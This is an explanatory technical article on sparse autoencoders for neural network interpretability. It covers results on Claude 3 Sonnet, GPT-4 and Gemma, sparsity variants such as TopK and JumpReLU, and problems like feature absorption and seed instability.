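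Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model more closely, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Setting the latent to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

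They had picked this latent because it was easy to check. To judge typical ones, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 sets of examples from 162 latents and neurons. The sets included weak activity as well as strong, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing in their top examples. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the inputs and the words the unit made more likely. The group took a score above 8 to mean quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

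One person on the team did the ratings, which excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were dead or almost never active. An automated test also favored latents over neurons. Anthropic's model Claude was given only a written description of a unit and judged which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Readable latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network had learned. To check this, Bricken's group randomly shuffled the trained network's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled network. Many of the new latents still responded to single tokens, but the group could not interpret most of the others. Some simple latents therefore come from the data alone, while the more complex ones depend on what the network has learned.

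### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method could work on a large commercial model by training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared samples of 100 latents and 100 neurons and again found the latents easier to interpret. For 82% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had activity that correlated above 0.3 with the latent's, so most latents did not just duplicate individual neurons.

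Some latents represented fairly abstract concepts. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, the same mistake in two other programming languages, and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Clamping it to a high value made the model produce an error message for code that had no errors. When the code did have a bug, clamping the latent to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output of the corrected code.

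The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In each of several languages, it had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge. When Templeton's group clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

The same latent responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. A latent for software backdoors also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both text and images, and these results suggest that it represents some concepts along the same direction in both. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such latents are.

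The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on its frequency. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance was even when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, this is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City.

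### GPT-4 and the scaling laws

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from five-sixths of the way through the network. Their design keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, which lets the researcher directly set L0, the number of active latents.

They also worked out how the error depends on size. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the result of others, and developers of language models already used such formulas to plan expensive runs. For autoencoders on GPT-4 with n latents, k of them active, Gao's group fitted a formula that one can rearrange as

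L = A × n⁻ˢ + E

where L is the unexplained share of the variation (1 − R²) and the other three quantities depend only on k:

- A = 0.61 × k^0.26
- s = 0.017 + 0.042 × ln k
- E = 0.27 × k^(−0.085)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and s determines how fast. The second term, E, is a floor that more latents do not lower. The formula gives these values for two settings of k:

| k | s | E | L with 131,072 latents | L with 1,048,576 latents |
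|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The error falls steadily but slowly as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary reduces the part of the error above the floor by 11%, and halving that part takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. With 128 active latents, halving it takes a dictionary about 23 times as large.

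The floor suggests that some of the variation does not consist of sparse directions. Gao and colleagues mention unstructured noise as one possibility. But the floor can't be a true limit, since an infinitely wide autoencoder could memorise every activation. The floor applies only to the range of sizes they tested.

Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before training leveled off grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. Compute grows with the product of latents and tokens, so the larger run needs about 45 times as much. Gao's group did not have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder until it leveled off. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

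Templeton and colleagues fitted similar scaling laws to their own loss, which combines error and sparsity, and used them to decide how long to train their largest autoencoder. Such laws made large runs predictable enough to plan, but they predict only the loss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of their latents, especially those for GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things in random examples rather than the ones that activated them most strongly.

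### How much performance the reconstruction loses

Explained variance treats all errors alike, even though some matter much more than others to the network. A more direct test runs the network on the reconstructions, as in the earlier Pythia-70M example, and measures how much worse it predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared this with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

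Their main dictionary recovered 79%. A much larger one, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%.

On the same measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. This score overstates the quality of the reconstructions, because Gao and colleagues worked on the residual stream. All the information from earlier layers passes through it, so setting it to zero ruins the model's predictions, and even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They therefore also expressed the loss in terms of training compute. When reconstructions replaced the activations of a single layer, GPT-4's loss rose to a level that a language model could reach with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

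What the autoencoder left out therefore mattered to GPT-4's predictions. The loss also depends on which activations the reconstruction replaces. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream hurt predictions more than reconstructions of a single attention or MLP layer's output, even though both left roughly the same share of variance unexplained. A single layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so errors in its output have less effect.

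### Open collections

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers could not run experiments on the models' activations. Gao's group released their code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model. Few academic groups could afford to train a full set for newer models.

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, in August 2024. It has separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, and it covers a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, and variants with different levels of sparsity bring the number of autoencoders above 2,000. They trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

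Storing activations was a large part of the work. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one location in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes, and the project saved about 20 pebibytes in total. The team calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as recomputing them.

Google DeepMind released the successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the versions trained to chat. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. Besides autoencoders, it contains transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input.

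Alibaba's Qwen team followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope*, which covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. It has two autoencoders per layer, 544 in total. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 to 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100. The team trained them with the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues introduced to reduce dead latents, and almost all the autoencoders ended up with a negligible number of dead latents.

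*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a smaller collection by an individual developer, has an autoencoder with 40,960 latents for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Each autoencoder was trained on 110 million tokens of code, less than 3% of the amount used for even the smallest autoencoders in Gemma Scope.

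## Ways to enforce sparsity

The autoencoders for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 did without the L1 penalty that the 2023 work relied on. Their makers wanted to avoid shrinkage.

For example, if a latent should be 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss (2 − z)² + 0.4z is smallest at z = 1.8. The penalty lowers the latent's value without increasing sparsity, because the latent is active either way.

The same calculation for a feature of strength s gives s − 0.2, or zero if s is below 0.2. A single number therefore controls both how many weak values the penalty removes and how much it subtracts from the strong ones. A fixed penalty for each active latent would instead remove weak latents and leave the rest at their full values. If the fixed penalty is 0.4, keeping a latent lowers the total loss only when dropping it would add more than 0.4 to the squared error, which happens when s² > 0.4, or s > 0.63.

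| True strength | Value under the L1 penalty | Value under a fixed charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Training cannot directly penalize the number of active features, because that count has no useful gradient. The main sparse autoencoder variants get a similar result in different ways.

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder's work into two decisions: whether a latent is active, and how strongly. For latent i, with encoder weights wᵢ:

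gᵢ = wᵢ·(a − b) + eᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ wᵢ·(a − b) + mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate gᵢ determines whether the latent is active, and the scale rᵢ and offset mᵢ set its value. Both steps use the same encoder weights, so this design adds only two learned parameters per latent.

The on-off step blocks the gradient to the gate, so the loss has an additional term:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖a − â_g‖²

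Here, â_g is the decoder's output from the gates' positive values. The L1 penalty now applies only to the gates, and the last term rewards gates for detecting the features that are present. Training holds the decoder fixed when computing this term's gradient, so the shrunken gate values don't affect the dictionary. Results got worse when the group let this term change the decoder too.

The extra decoding adds 50% to the compute for each training update, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. At many places in the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the gated version still needed half the L0 to recover the same share of the model's performance. Its reconstructions showed almost no shrinkage.

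Correcting the values accounts for only a small part of this gain. The group froze the directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap with the gated autoencoder, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also led training to worse directions. The effect on interpretability was less clear. Raters who did not know which type of autoencoder each latent came from judged 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

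### TopK and BatchTopK

The design that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, called TopK, has no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps only the k largest weighted sums:

z = TopK(W(a − b))

TopK's main loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖a − â‖². To check for shrinkage, the researchers held the set of active latents fixed and searched for values that would reconstruct better. On average, the best values were higher than the original ones for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents and equal L0, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and about as well as Gated, and it changed the model's predictions less than either.

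TopK has two weaknesses of its own. First, it overfits to the k used in training, so the reconstruction error rose when Gao's group kept many more than k latents afterwards. They prevented this by adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k latents and given an eighth of the weight. Second, TopK uses exactly k latents for every activation, regardless of how much the activation contains.

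Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed that rule. For a batch of n activations, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values in the whole batch. The following example has three images, one activation each, with five latents and k = 2:

| Image | Values before selection | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0.2 | 3.0 |
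| Dog on a lawn | 0.1, 2.4, 1.9, 0.3, 0 | 2.4, 1.9 | 2.4, 1.9 |
| Street market | 0.4, 1.2, 1.6, 2.2, 1.5 | 2.2, 1.6 | 2.2, 1.6, 1.5 |

Both methods keep six values, but TopK keeps a value of only 0.2 in the sky and discards one of 1.5 in the market. If the five directions are at right angles to each other and the values are correct, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values, which is 3.96 for TopK and 1.75 for BatchTopK.

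The drawback is that the latents an image keeps depend on the other images in its batch. The market image might keep only two latents if the other two images were equally crowded. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with one fixed threshold for all latents. They set this threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches (1.5 in the example batch).

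With BatchTopK, the number of active latents on text ranged from one to more than 80 per token. The lowest counts came from the marker at the start of each passage, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at every k tested, on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

### JumpReLU

Thresholds can also be part of training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, begin with a problem that an ordinary encoder has even without an L1 penalty. A latent's weighted sum is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Lowering the latent's bias removes these false alarms, but it takes the same amount off every correct value. JumpReLU gives each latent a separate threshold θᵢ instead. If pᵢ is the latent's weighted sum plus its bias, then

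zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This loss contains the fixed charge from the first table. For a single activation, its slope with respect to θᵢ is zero, because a tiny change in the threshold almost never switches a latent on or off. The average over many activations does change smoothly. Raising θᵢ a little switches the latent off wherever its value was just above the threshold, and each time this saves λ and adds some error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

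(average added error at the threshold − λ) × (how densely the values lie there)

The training program estimates this slope from the values within a narrow window around θᵢ. Narrowing the window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer values fall inside it. In the example with one latent, dropping a value of θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. For λ = 0.4, θ is 0.63, as in the table.

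Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than Gated and at least as well as TopK. Five raters found the three types about equally interpretable. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, because it doesn't need the sorting that TopK uses or the second decoding that Gated uses.

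Like TopK, JumpReLU produces some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. A greater inconvenience is that researchers set λ rather than L0, so they need several training runs to reach a particular L0. BatchTopK avoids this, but whether it outperforms JumpReLU depends on the model and the measure. Bussmann's group found that BatchTopK did better at every setting tested on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had lower reconstruction error but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16, the sparsest setting.

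### Comparing the variants

The groups that proposed these variants mostly compared them by reconstruction at equal L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on the same data and scored them on eight measures. The main results are for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B.

At an L0 below 100, reconstructions from BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries), p-annealing (which gradually changes the L1 penalty into something closer to a count) and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most types performed about equally, but p-annealing and ReLU still did worse.

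This order did not hold for the other measures. Matryoshka, only fifth in reconstruction, did best on most measures of how well latents isolate and separate known concepts. P-annealing had less feature absorption than Gated, meaning fewer cases where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. The plain ReLU autoencoder did best at detecting a known concept from a single latent when its L0 was above 200. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared 36 autoencoders for the same model and gave TopK and p-annealing the highest interpretability scores. Better reconstruction at equal L0 is a technical gain, but it is a poor predictor of which dictionary will be most useful.

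### Adding a penalty to TopK

In June 2026, a group working on image encoders put a sparsity penalty back. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, observe that TopK does not train the values it discards, since they never reach the reconstruction. A latent can come close to selection on many unrelated images at no cost. They tried two penalties, both applied before the selection:

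- The off-support penalty adds up the values that TopK is about to discard. It leaves the selected values alone, so it does not shrink them.
- The ratio penalty divides the sum of an image's latent values by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal values of 1 give 4/2 = 2, while a single value of 2 gives 1. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours concentration and not small values.

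Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. The other latents get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty would only push them towards zero. When this restriction was removed in one CLIP experiment, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

They tested CLIP, Google's image-text encoder SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. These are the ImageNet results for k = 32:

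| Encoder and method | Explained variance | Monosemanticity score | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, TopK only | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.220 |
| CLIP, off-support | 0.774 | 0.526 | 0.278 |
| CLIP, ratio | 0.777 | 0.503 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2, TopK only | 0.774 | 0.586 | 0.285 |
| SigLIP2, off-support | 0.774 | 0.594 | 0.310 |
| SigLIP2, ratio | 0.775 | 0.586 | 0.286 |
| Supervised, TopK only | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
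| Supervised, off-support | 0.780 | 0.474 | 0.384 |
| Supervised, ratio | 0.800 | 0.414 | 0.310 |

The monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, as measured by the encoder itself and weighted towards images that activate the latent strongly. Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. The off-support penalty raised both scores with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The gain was large for the supervised encoder, on which TopK had done worst, and slight for SigLIP2. Purity is the more independent check, because Jacquier and colleagues chose λ to maximise the monosemanticity score on validation data.

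The ratio penalty improved these scores less but made the autoencoder less sensitive to changes in k. For CLIP, it reduced the damage from keeping fewer latents than in training. With either penalty, keeping more than k latents no longer raised the error.

### How L0 changes what the latents learn

All these methods require the researcher to choose L0, directly or through λ. Plots of error against L0 show that sparser descriptions are less accurate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the choice of L0 can also change the directions the autoencoder learns.

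A small case shows why. Let "dog" and "grass" be features at right angles, both of strength 1, and suppose that half of the activations with a dog also contain grass. The autoencoder has one latent for each feature but may use only one latent at a time. It can either keep the dog latent's direction correct, at (1, 0), or tilt it towards grass, to (0.85, 0.53):

| Activation contains | Squared error, correct direction | Squared error, tilted direction |
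|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0 | 0.28 |
| Dog and grass | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The tilted direction reconstructs the inputs better, so training will make the dog latent partly represent grass. If two latents could be active at once, the correct directions would reconstruct everything exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained autoencoders. In one experiment, they used five artificial features, with two active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions, but one with an L0 of 1.8 mixed the co-occurring feature into the latents for the other four, even though its training started from the correct solution. When they made that feature less likely to occur with the others, the four latents included a negative amount of it.

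A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the reconstruction error was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for the true dictionary. A researcher comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. This weakens the comparisons that the variants' inventors relied on, at least at low L0. Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct. Training could recover from a starting L0 of 20 but not fully from a starting L0 of 2.

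Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well a few latents could predict labels in more than 100 tasks for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, whereas many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The researchers also propose measuring the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, which requires no labels and rises when latents mix features. In the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In one Gemma layer, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one.

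Other evidence favours lower values. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, although scores on two of their tests of separating concepts were highest at an L0 above 400. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Jacquier's group found that CLIP's monosemanticity score on ImageNet fell from 0.498 at k = 32 to 0.424 at k = 128. These results don't contradict the case for a higher L0, because a latent can respond to similar-looking images even if its direction mixes features that occur together. The only real networks Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested were language models, so it is unclear from their work whether the 8 latents per token that Fel and colleagues allowed for DINOv2 are too few.

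### Transcoders and crosscoders

Some related methods keep the sparse latents but change what the decoder must produce. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, not how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c)

where x is the layer's input and ŷ is the prediction. The L1 penalty is the original choice, and the other ways to enforce sparsity work here as well.

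*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives an example of the problem that transcoders address. Suppose there is one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, and the first has a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this latent helps activate a latent in the second autoencoder. On another sentence it might have no such effect, because the MLP is non-linear, so the two autoencoders alone cannot reveal the general rule for how one latent affects the other.

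With transcoders, part of the connection between two latents is the same for every input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) explains that an earlier latent's contribution to a later one is its current value, which depends on the input, times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder weights. If the value is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 1.5 to the later one's weighted sum. However, the transcoder replaces the layer with an approximation, which may compute similar outputs in a different way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the input of one MLP and help to predict the outputs of all later ones.

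Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, share latents across several layers. The encoder combines weighted sums from all the layers into one value for each latent, and the decoder gives each latent a separate direction for each layer. A crosscoder can therefore represent a feature that persists through ten layers with one latent, whereas separate autoencoders would need one for each layer.

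The activations can also come from two models, such as a language model before and after chat training. If a latent's decoder direction has almost no length in one model, this suggests that only the other model represents the feature. However, shrinkage can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The usual L1 penalty for crosscoders multiplies each latent's value by the total length of its decoder directions, so it can push a short direction all the way to zero.

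## Whether there is one correct set of features

All these designs assume that a layer builds its activations from particular directions. If it does, autoencoders with different sizes, starting weights or training data should find the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (made of units that don't break down into smaller ones). Sparse autoencoders have trouble meeting each of these conditions.

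### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one broad latent divides into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for words that start with L in one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, one for capital L and one for lower-case l. A split like this does little harm, because anyone who wants to detect both can combine the two latents.

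Feature absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one, is harder to notice. Suppose an image encoder represents "dog" with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a beagle. Every beagle is a dog, so (0, 1) never occurs alone. An autoencoder with two latents can then reconstruct every dog perfectly in two different ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
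| Encoder weights of the dog latent | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Decoder direction of the dog latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction of the beagle latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Values of the two latents for another breed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Values of the two latents for a beagle | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Under absorption, the beagle latent's direction already includes the dog direction, and the negative encoder weight stops the dog latent from activating on beagles. The L1 penalty for a beagle drops from 2λ to λ. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the beagle latent's value rises to 1.41, so the penalty drops only to 1.41λ. Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, so the lower penalty pushes training toward absorption.

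Chanin and colleagues prove that even a small step towards absorption pays. Let δ run from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption. If p is the share of activations with a beagle and q the share with another breed, the average penalty is

λ × ((2 − δ)p + q)

This falls steadily as δ rises. As more breeds get their own latents, the dog latent fires on fewer dogs. Its top examples would still all show dogs, so a researcher who looked only at those would mistake it for a general dog detector.

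The real case Chanin's group examined most closely concerns spelling. In an autoencoder for the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The group compared both latents with a supervised probe for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the probe only about a fifth as much as the general latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than doing the same to any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the group first removed the S component from the latent's direction.

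They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents and in those with a lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the general latent still fires weakly. In a toy experiment where the strength of the general feature varied, for example, its latent had a value of 0.22 when it should have been 1. They measured absorption only for first letters, which they chose because the correct answer is known for every token. The rates for other concepts, such as dog breeds, could be quite different.

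### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem with it. Suppose the autoencoder has one latent for dogs, and a quarter of the dogs are beagles. If the latent's direction is (1, 0), the squared error averages 0.25 per dog. Tilting the direction to (0.96, 0.29) lowers the average to 0.17, because the improvement on beagles outweighs a small new error on every other breed. The latent now includes some "beagle" even when it fires on another breed. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct this, since the latent fires on the same images either way.

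Hedging resembles the mixing of dog and grass in the previous section, but it comes from having too few latents in total rather than from a limit on how many can be active at once. It can happen without a hierarchy, as long as the features are positively or negatively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

To look for hedging in real models, the three researchers added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent's direction includes part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with movement along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the movement was far larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one test they added a single latent,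 which came to respond to style-sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Changing the size of the dictionary therefore exchanges one error for the other.

### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity on eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the combined autoencoder was counting it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents,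 including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

A larger dictionary fills such gaps, but some of its extra latents may be unnecessary combinations. Leask's group give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active at a time. The sparsity objective therefore favours the nine, even though they contain no new information.

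"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether real latents are combinations of simpler ones by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. In another test, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and had to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder about the same size as the meta-SAE.

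The parts explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the larger dictionary's latents unexplained. A shared component could also arise because the network has a separate feature for Einstein and stores it in a direction close to the one for scientists. The experiment is stronger evidence that, with this method, the size of the dictionary largely determines whether "Einstein" or "scientist" appears as a unit. Leask's group conclude that researchers should try several sizes and choose one to suit the task.

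### Different starting weights

Even at a fixed size, the result depends on the random weights that training starts from, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

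By this measure, the two autoencoders, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%. Comparing autoencoders from more seeds raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were as easy to describe as the shared ones. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and its description scored 0.46. On average, though, latents that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions.

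The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or allowed more to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the published Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between its dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

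Counting latents treats them all as equally important. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in a new run and compared that with the latent's effect. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

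Gerasimov's group also found that unstable latents are not simply noise. If some activations spread evenly over a plane, many pairs of directions describe that plane equally well, so each run can find a different pair but the same plane. In a synthetic model with this kind of structure, autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the same space but not the same individual directions. The low overlap is therefore still a problem for anyone who treats a particular latent as a unit of the network, but less of one for someone who wants to know what information a layer contains.

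### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general latents general. The design appears in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025). It trains several dictionaries of increasing size, m₁ < m₂ < … < c, inside one autoencoder. Each consists of the first m latents and must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. In the form for an L1 penalty, the loss is

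L = Σₘ (‖a − âₘ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ))

where âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. With TopK or BatchTopK, the penalty term disappears. The sizes can stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

The beagle example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the dog latent. If that latent does not fire on a beagle, the dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it fires with a value of 1, the squared error is 1. Unless λ is large, not firing now adds more to the error than it removes from the penalty.

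*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the results of Matryoshka sparse autoencoders on language models as best or close to best at detecting concepts with a few latents, removing a chosen concept and removing misleading correlations, which agrees with SAEBench. Scores also held steady or improved as dictionaries grew. But the paper notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents from one run to the next.

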